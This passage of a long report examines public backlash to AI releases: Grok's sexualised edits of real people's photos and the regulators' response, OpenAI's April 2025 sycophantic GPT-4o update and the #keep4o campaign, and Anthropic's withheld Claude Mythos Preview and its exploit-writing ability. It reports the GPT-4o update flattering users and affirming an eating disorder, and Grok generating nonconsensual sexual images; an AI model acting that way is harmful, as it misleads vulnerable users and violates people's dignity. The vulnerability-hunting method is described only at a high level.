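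Other governments were not satisfied. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, welcomed the changes, as did Ofcom, but Ofcom's investigation continued. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI on 23 January, and the European Commission announced a formal investigation on 26 January. French police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. These authorities were asking whether X had broken the law in December, which filters added in January could not change.

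The stronger limits also applied to only part of the service. On 20 January AI Forensics could still produce sexualised images of individuals with Grok. It had analysed about 2,000 user conversations from outside X and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It gave French authorities the conversations that seemed to involve minors. Campaigners asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores because they considered the restrictions inadequate.

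Protection may have been uneven because regulators had more power over X than over Grok's separate website. Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users see one another's content. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its investigation. AI Forensics similarly pointed out that the EU's Digital Services Act covered X but not Grok's own site and app. A company in that position can move an unpopular feature out of public view instead of removing it. It is not known whether xAI intended this, and the website was already more permissive than X.

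Musk and some of his allies saw the pressure on X as the threat. After Starmer said all options were open, including action against X as a whole, Musk accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, called for sanctions on Britain if it banned the network. A ban on X would have silenced many people who had never asked Grok for a picture, but a narrower order against image editing would have avoided that problem.

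### Where the case stood in December 2026

In March xAI restricted Grok's image tool on its website and app to paying subscribers. When WIRED investigated again in June, it found sexual deepfakes of famous women still online there. But IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that researchers told the magazine the filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that such images had become noticeably rarer on X. In October The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the people had not consented.

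Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had violated the country's privacy law. The two investigations with the largest possible fines were still open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) can lead to a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found a weakness in how X blocked unverified accounts from seeing pornography, which X corrected immediately. The weakness was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and Ofcom had reached no finding on those reports.

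The European case was undecided too. Vergnolle argues that EU law required X to assess the risks of Grok, and notes that none of X's three annual risk reports did. One of those reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a low risk. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that a platform can't leave an integrated service out of its assessment, and fears that if the law fails in a case this clear, it will also fail against disinformation or addictive design.

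Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over altered pictures of her. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March and asked for an immediate court order against such images, and the British MP Jess Asato sued in June. Irish police had 244 investigations open by early March, about half of them involving child sexual abuse material.

New laws may outlast all these cases. In January the British government rushed into force an offence of creating intimate images of people without their consent. An EU ban on AI systems for making such images, or sexual images of children, took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) explains that companies may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against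 this use. The rule applies before release, the stage at which xAI failed, whether the product is a social network or a separate app.

The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement system. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban as much as it needed to enforce its existing rules vigorously.

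### Who was harmed, who complained and what changed

| Product | Who had a grievance | Who complained | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | People whom its pictures stereotyped, people without access | Researchers, would-be users | Varied the people shown, opened to all after six months |
| Stable Diffusion | Artists, real people in sexual images | Artists, a congresswoman, later users who disliked stricter training | Filtered the training data of later versions |
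| Gemini | Users who received false pictures or refusals | Users, conservative politicians and commentators, Musk | Suspended all images of people for six months |
| Grok | Women and children in altered photographs | Victims, campaigners, governments, later users who disliked the filters | Limited images to subscribers, then blocked revealing edits of real people on X |

Google suspended its feature about two days after the complaints spread, while X took two weeks from the start of the surge to forbid revealing edits of real people. The severity of the harm can't explain the difference, because the edits on X showed real women and children whom acquaintances could recognise. Gemini's images of soldiers were misleading and offended some people, but the soldiers were invented.

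Users' interests probably explain more. Gemini's mistakes made the product worse for its users, and false pictures of history are embarrassing for a company that sells itself on finding accurate information. People who asked Grok for an image of a stranger in a bikini usually got what they wanted, and the person harmed was the stranger. X also benefited from the traffic. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on 6 January that four days of that month had brought the highest engagement in the network's history, though he did not mention the images. Pressure therefore had to come from outside the customer base, and such pressure takes longer to organise.

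CIR makes a more direct comparison. It notes that ChatGPT, which filters unsafe requests, and Google's Nano Banana image model, which prohibits sexually explicit content, had suffered far less visible abuse than Grok, and takes this as evidence that even basic safeguards work. However, neither product replied to strangers' photographs on a social network, so abuse of them would have been harder to see. Comparing Grok before and after its filters were strengthened avoids part of this problem, because the account stayed on X with the same owner and the same public replies. The sexual images became much rarer once the stronger filters were in place.

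Those filters drew new complaints from users on Reddit and deepfake forums, according to WIRED. Some may have wanted harmless pictures that the filters blocked by mistake. Others were angry because the filters worked as intended and stopped them from undressing people in images.

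## GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the anger of users, 2025

The 2025 backlash against OpenAI came from its own customers, whereas Grok's altered pictures mostly harmed people who had never asked for them. In April OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered them less, and users campaigned to get the old model back. They objected mainly to losing something they liked, so better safeguards could hardly have prevented their complaints. In September OpenAI added a safeguard for people in distress, which angered some of the same users.

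### The flattering update of April 2025

When OpenAI adjusts its chat models with reinforcement learning, it combines several signals of what makes a good reply. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

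OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users excessively. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account of the episode, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and received them.

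Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users approved. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It later described the release as "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over problems with a model's personality, even if the metrics were good.

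The rollback removed a version that people had used for only a few days, but GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 15 months when OpenAI removed it.

### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported that, with web search, the model's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. On prompts designed to provoke flattery, the company had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing flattery can make users less satisfied.

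ChatGPT also gained a router, a program that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers each request. On the same day, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from the app. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that users got no transition period. Old conversations reopened in GPT-5, but developers could still use the earlier models through the API.

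The launch also went badly for technical reasons. The router was down for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that users posted petitions and farewells within hours and that some cancelled their subscriptions.

On 8 August Altman said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users did not get it back. OpenAI also doubled Plus subscribers' GPT-5 limits and made the new model warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". The company said its tests found no rise in sycophancy, according to Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*. Altman admitted the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits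 OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

### Safety, cost and product design

Several changes came at once, and OpenAI made them for different reasons.

| Date | Change | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2025 | Withdrew the flattering update | Safety and quality |
| 7 August 2025 | Made ChatGPT's default model less flattering | Safety and quality |
| 7 August 2025 | Removed older models from the app | Simpler product |
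| 7 August 2025 | Introduced the router | Simpler product, possibly lower cost |
| Late September 2025 | Began moving sensitive messages to other models | Safety |
| 11 December 2025 | Stopped switching free and Go users to reasoning models automatically | Speed or cost |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Focus on more popular models |

Safety was probably not OpenAI's main reason for removing GPT-4o. The company brought the model back within days and never withdrew it from developers, which it would have had little reason to do if it had thought the model too dangerous to keep. Altman publicly complained about the menu of models, which he called a "very confusing mess". There is still a case for seeing the removal as a safety measure. Shortly before the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had written that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency,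 and on 10 August Altman wrote that a small percentage of users could not keep a clear line between reality and fiction.

The role of cost is harder to establish. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, explained that the router chose between cheaper, weaker models and stronger, more expensive ones. Sending easy questions to a cheap model can save money, and some users suspected that OpenAI was misleading them about what they were getting.

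The dispute returned in December, when OpenAI made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant the default for free users and subscribers to its low-cost Go plan, and stopped sending their harder questions to reasoning models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treated the change as a way to save money. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* linked it to people's preference for quick answers. Both explanations could be right, since the fastest model was also the cheapest.

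### What #Keep4o campaigners wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that carried the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read and labelled them all. About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work and 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion, including 6% that did both.

People who relied on GPT-4o for work had learned its quirks and built routines around it. One called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Others found GPT-5 less creative or less pleasant to work with. People who treated GPT-4o as a companion wrote about grief and betrayal. Some had named it and did not believe another model could replace it: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A few credited it with relieving their anxiety or depression.

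Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned private disappointment into a public campaign. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. About half of 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" made such claims. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief. Lai attributes the pattern to reactance, a tendency to resist when somebody takes away a freedom. This is plausible, but the two measures overlap, because complaining about losing a choice is already close to claiming a right to choose.

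The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of about four each, so a few busy campaigners could have shaped the results. Almost 59% of the posts fitted none of the study's ten labels. The campaign also extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares Japanese and English reactions and quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked to be able to choose the earlier model.

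People disagreed about what the attachment meant. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that #keep4o expressed grief rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its removal, which would make the attachment itself a safety problem. Lai's findings about work suggest that grief is too narrow an explanation. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison summarised, saw an ethical difficulty on both sides, because ChatGPT should be more careful with people who ask it for life advice, but losing that support without warning can also hurt them.

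### Moving sensitive conversations to other models

On 2 September OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would switch conversations to a reasoning model when it detected signs of acute distress, regardless of which model the user had chosen. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) explained that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. The company began testing the switch on the last weekend of September and introduced parental controls the following Monday.

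OpenAI introduced a safety routing system and parental controls in response to cases in which ChatGPT had encouraged delusions. The company also faced a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*.

Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back* described GPT-4o users as furious that ChatGPT could automatically switch them to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation. They had campaigned for the right to choose GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to the "strong reactions" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said that each switch was temporary and applied to individual messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if asked.

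Such a system is bound to affect people who are not in danger. OpenAI later estimated that 0.03% of messages suggested heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If a detector caught every such message but also flagged 1% of the others, it would flag three out of 10,000 messages correctly and about 100 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives to find rare cases. Users who chose GPT-4o for its tone will notice these mistakes, even if each one seems trivial to the company.

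The potential benefit is also large. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which would be around a million people based on August's 700 million weekly users. Mental health specialists compared the models' replies in difficult conversations and found that the October update of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o about severe mental health symptoms, 42% fewer about emotional reliance and 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm. The specialists agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

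These figures support using the October model for such conversations, but they are much weaker evidence that replacing GPT-4o in August made people safer. On an automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the mid-August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the October version. OpenAI gave no score for GPT-4o on this test.

### The end of GPT-4o in ChatGPT

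On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered more warmth and better support for creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. If the percentage included free users, who could not select GPT-4o, the share was higher among users who could.

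Altman had promised plenty of notice, but most users got 15 days. Businesses and schools could keep GPT-4o in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers still had it through the API. OpenAI later gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3, according to its *Model release notes*.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* that the campaign was still active in February. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a much larger study than Lai's, sorted roughly 57,400 posts about #keep4o by theme. Around 30% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, 11% about collective action, and 10% about users' rights and AI governance.

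Users who campaigned for GPT-4o won six more months with it and a warmer tone in its successors. OpenAI also promised fewer unnecessary refusals and less preaching. But it kept its safeguards for vulnerable users and extended them in May 2026 so that ChatGPT would recognise risks that emerge gradually.

### Reactions to other releases on Reddit

The #keep4o studies looked only at people who had joined a campaign, but the Reddit study by Rahimzadeh and colleagues also covers people who were pleased or indifferent. Its 668,063 posts came from 20 forums about AI. The researchers used a language model to identify which AI models each post mentioned, and to label posts that named only one model as positive, neutral or negative towards it. The labels scored 0.82 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy when checked against 150 posts that people had rated.

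The periods before and after each release were equally long, at 46 days for OpenAI, and depended on how often the company released models.

| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive share (points) | Change in negative share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5,149 | 4,909 | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 119 | 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 |
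| Claude 4 | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 |

After GPT-5's release, the neutral share of posts fell by 6.8 points, nearly twice as much as the positive share. This suggests that many of the new critics would otherwise have posted neutrally, though the study did not follow individuals. The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. At that average pace, it would have risen by less than one point between the two periods, so the long-term trend explains little of the jump.

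To explain the changes, the researchers used software to sort the posts into topics and then read samples themselves. After GPT-5, complaints about declining performance rose by 9.3 points and complaints about removed features by 6.8. People described GPT-5 as a forced replacement for something they used in their work or had grown close to, which matches Lai's findings.

The main problem with DeepSeek R1 was errors and outages that kept people from using it. Posts comparing it with other models rose by 11.2 points and often expressed admiration.

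When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, most users could not yet try the voice and camera features it had demonstrated, and the share of posts about disappointed expectations rose by 19.4 points, the largest change in the study. The share of negative posts rose by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance.

Claude 4 came out alongside the wide release of Claude Code, a programming tool. In the researchers' samples, the share of posts mentioning the tool rose from 13% before the release to 64% after. Complaints about prices and usage limits also rose by 3.1 points, but praise for the tool outweighed them.

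### How talk of safety changed

The share of posts about a topic labelled "Trust & Safety Concerns" fell by 3.3 percentage points after GPT-5's release, at the height of the backlash. The data end on 21 September, before OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to other models, so this safeguard can't have caused the rise in negative posts.

The comparison for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released on 12 November, does cover the safeguard. The 46 days before the release began on 27 September, the weekend when the switching started. In that period, about 550 posts, more than a tenth of the total, complained of reduced abilities, excessive filtering or censorship. This fits the reports of anger at the new safeguard, although the topic also included complaints about lost abilities unrelated to safety.

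The researchers' choice of statistical test implies that fewer than five of the 4,909 posts after GPT-5.1 fell under the same topic. So many complaints are unlikely to have disappeared almost entirely. The software divided the posts into 365 batches, drew up topics for each batch and scored each post only against that batch's topics. Similar complaints could therefore be counted under different topic names, and a topic called "Moderation Restriction Frustration" rose by 3.5 points at the same time. The fall in safety talk after GPT-5 could have the same explanation. The positive and negative shares are more reliable because they do not depend on these topics.

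The people in these Reddit forums are also probably more technical than most users and earlier to take up AI, so representative surveys are a better guide to general opinion. One person can write many posts. The comparison also cannot separate reactions to a model from reactions to other events in the same weeks, such as the bug that followed Claude 4.1.

### Could safeguards have prevented the anger?

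By OpenAI's measures, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o and flattered people less. The company and its partners had also spent 5,000 hours testing it for dangerous uses and added protections against biological weapons. None of this satisfied the angry users, who wanted the old model back. Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend that companies keep established models available during transitions, announce only features that people can use, and prepare for high demand, none of which requires making models safer.

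The reduction in flattery may have caused some of the anger, since users called GPT-5 cold. OpenAI could have tested this by keeping GPT-4o in the menu when it launched GPT-5. If people had still been as angry, the new model's tone or quality would have been a more likely cause than the loss of GPT-4o. Instead, OpenAI restored GPT-4o, repaired the router and raised usage limits within the same few days, so nobody can tell which change calmed people most.

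Discouraging emotional dependence on GPT-4o from the start might have prevented some of the grief, though fewer people might have liked the model. By August 2025 OpenAI had no easy option. Keeping GPT-4o available respected its users' wishes but left vulnerable people talking to a model that the company knew could miss signs of delusion. Sending sensitive messages to another model reduced that risk but took GPT-4o away in the emotional conversations for which many users valued it most.

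## Claude Mythos Preview and the choice not to release it, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, less than two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected organisations would get it, to let them repair important systems first. Security experts accused Anthropic of seeking publicity, software developers complained about who had access, and finance officials in several countries called meetings with their banks.

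### How the model became public

News of the model first got out by accident. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable. One was a draft blog post that called Claude Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and described a plan to give defenders early access. Anthropic blamed human error in configuring its publishing software. Within days it also leaked the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026).

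Anthropic's official announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Project Glasswing was the programme for using the model defensively, with eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and promised to report publicly within 90 days. It did not plan a general release of this model, but hoped to release equally capable ones once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

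Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which is more than 240 pages long, was the first the company had published for a model without putting that model on general sale. Anthropic said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, had not required it to hold the model back. Readers argued about this in the discussion under *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on a forum about AI risk. One interpretation was that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might only mean that the danger was specific, rather than a general intelligence growing too powerful.

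Safety may not have been the only reason for withholding the model. Anthropic attributed the decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills, and the leaked draft had described the model as expensive to run.

### The evidence of danger

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to search for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. The researchers put a program and its source code in a system cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to check them and wrote a report. Another copy of the model then assessed whether the reported flaw was real and interesting. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old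 flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws but could rarely exploit them. Given flaws that Mozilla had since fixed in its Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later called this skill a primary reason for the limited release.

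Some of the examples were less alarming than they first appeared. The launch announcement highlighted a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit.

Outsiders could check very little in April because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes, which are short codes computed from a document. When the company later publishes a report, anyone can recompute its hash to confirm that the same text existed in April, though a match does not show that the flaw was serious. As evidence of severity, Carlini and colleagues reported that hired experts gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports.

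This was much stronger evidence than OpenAI had offered for GPT-2 in 2019, when it relied mainly on text samples and a list of possible harms. Researchers can test whether an exploit works, but nobody could test in advance how much fake articles would damage public debate. The delay also had a clearer purpose because software makers could use it to repair their programs, and no similar repair was possible for the harms of fake text.

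### Publicity, praise and unequal access

In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the announcement "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and said that reporters were repeating the company's claims uncritically. But he also wrote that the models had become better at attacking software, and that people who were panicking were right about the problem, though not necessarily about its timing.

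Schneier doubted that Mythos Preview was unique. Aisle, a company with its own AI tool for checking code, had found the same vulnerabilities using older, cheaper public models. A reader replied that Aisle had told the small models exactly where to look, and that they often reported flaws in code that had none. In a search through a large program, those false alarms could make the real flaws hard to pick out. Aisle's result was also about finding flaws, while Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to exploit them. Schneier himself distinguished between the two.

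*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay by Schneier and David Lie, treated the decision to withhold the model as evidence of seriousness. But it objected to a private company deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. The large partners mostly made widely used software. Language models and Anthropic's engineers are less familiar with medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' systems, and an attacker who knew one of those fields well could supply the missing expertise. The essay called for independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures and funded access for academics, but not for wide release of the model.

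Software developers were blunter. On launch day, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News (2026) wrote that the "haves" would now get the best models while the "have-nots" made do with something worse. Another wrote that a month earlier they might have believed Anthropic's explanation. In CounterPunch's *Putting the Calamity Makers in Charge* (2026), the columnist Binoy Kampmark distrusted any company that wins praise for fixing harm its own products cause. *cURL Toe to Toe With Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, accused Anthropic of trying to scare people into a "billionaire-run cartel of disinformation".

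The best-documented complaint came from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on phones, cars and servers worldwide. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he had signed a contract for access through the Linux Foundation and then waited for weeks. Someone else eventually ran the model on curl and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team rejected three as false alarms and reclassified one as an ordinary bug, leaving one low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", but he stressed that he had seen only one project and that AI tools in general were much better than older code scanners.

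Others in the field thought the announcement deserved attention. A security writer quoted in Tsai's *Mythos and Glasswing* would have liked to play down the announcement but called the model and the programme "very big deals".

### What later tests and repairs showed

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model independently and published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* within about a week of the announcement. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

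Willison (2026) took the test as support for Anthropic's claims. The test shows that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. But the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model could break into a well-protected company. Ten attempts is also a small sample. If Opus 4.6 had been equally likely to finish, there would still have been about an 11% chance of all three successes going to Mythos Preview.

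In a May retest, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second one, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute had estimated in February that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. These results support both Anthropic's claim of a jump in ability and Schneier's claim that other companies were close behind.

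Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. In a separate scan of free software, security firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

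These figures partly answer Schneier and Lie's question about how many false alarms the model raised, but they come from Anthropic itself and leave out reports that the model rated as less serious. Stenberg's one in five is far worse than 90.6%, but curl is an unusually hard test because people and other AI tools had already removed most of its flaws. With fewer real flaws left to find, false alarms were bound to make up a larger share of the reports.

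Maintainers of free software had patched only 75 (14%) of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found it "weird" that so few flaws had been fixed and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding them. Mozilla's experience is evidence against this, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

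Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's public records about five months after the launch in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Garrity counted 26,153 claimed findings, of which Anthropic had entered 2,736 in its public ledger and marked 202 as fixed. Another Anthropic page listed 421 fixes. Of the findings rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The 89% agreement Anthropic reported in April therefore looks unrepresentative.

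Garrity also doubted Anthropic's updated claim that 91.4% of findings were real, because the company had withdrawn 245 of them, more than it had marked as fixed. This objection is weaker because the withdrawn findings make up 9% of the ledger, close to the error rate Anthropic gave. However, most of the other findings were still awaiting a fix, and some could also turn out to be mistaken.

### Banks, ministers and regulators

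On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about the model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) first reported the meeting, and Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed it on television. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the launch.

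Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the decision as its own and tied any wider release of such models to better safeguards rather than official approval. The company was also fighting the administration in court because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence at the meeting as a sign that the concern about banks was separate from that dispute.

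Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey said that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). He wanted regulators to work out the implications quickly. In the open letter *AI cyber threats* (2026), British ministers Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) linked the letter to the announcement of new models and to the AI Security Institute's test of Mythos.

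In a letter to operators of essential services, Ofcom cited the institute's test of Mythos Preview and wrote that it marked "a clear escalation in capability". On 22 April an industry group convened by the Bank of England declared the financial sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The group's members were judging their own readiness. Three weeks later the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority were still telling firms to take active steps, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026).

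The earlier official steps have a documented connection to Mythos Preview, while the later ones concerned advanced models in general.

| Date in 2026 | Official action | Connection to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | US officials met bank chiefs | Sources at the time named it as the reason |
| 10 April | Canadian officials met banks | A finance ministry spokesperson said they had discussed it |
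| 15 April | British ministers wrote to businesses | The government's press release cited a test of it |
| Late April | Ofcom wrote to essential services | The letter named it |
| 5 May | US government agreed early access with several AI developers | Came afterwards and covered several companies |
| 15 May | British authorities issued a joint statement | Came afterwards and concerned advanced models in general |
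| 2 June | President Trump signed an executive order | Came afterwards and concerned advanced models in general |

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asked AI developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called it a marked change from his largely hands-off approach.

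Under the order, officials first develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency administers the tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that a developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence.

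Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Part of the scheme already existed. Several developers had agreed on 5 May to give a Commerce Department testing centre access to their models before release (EY).

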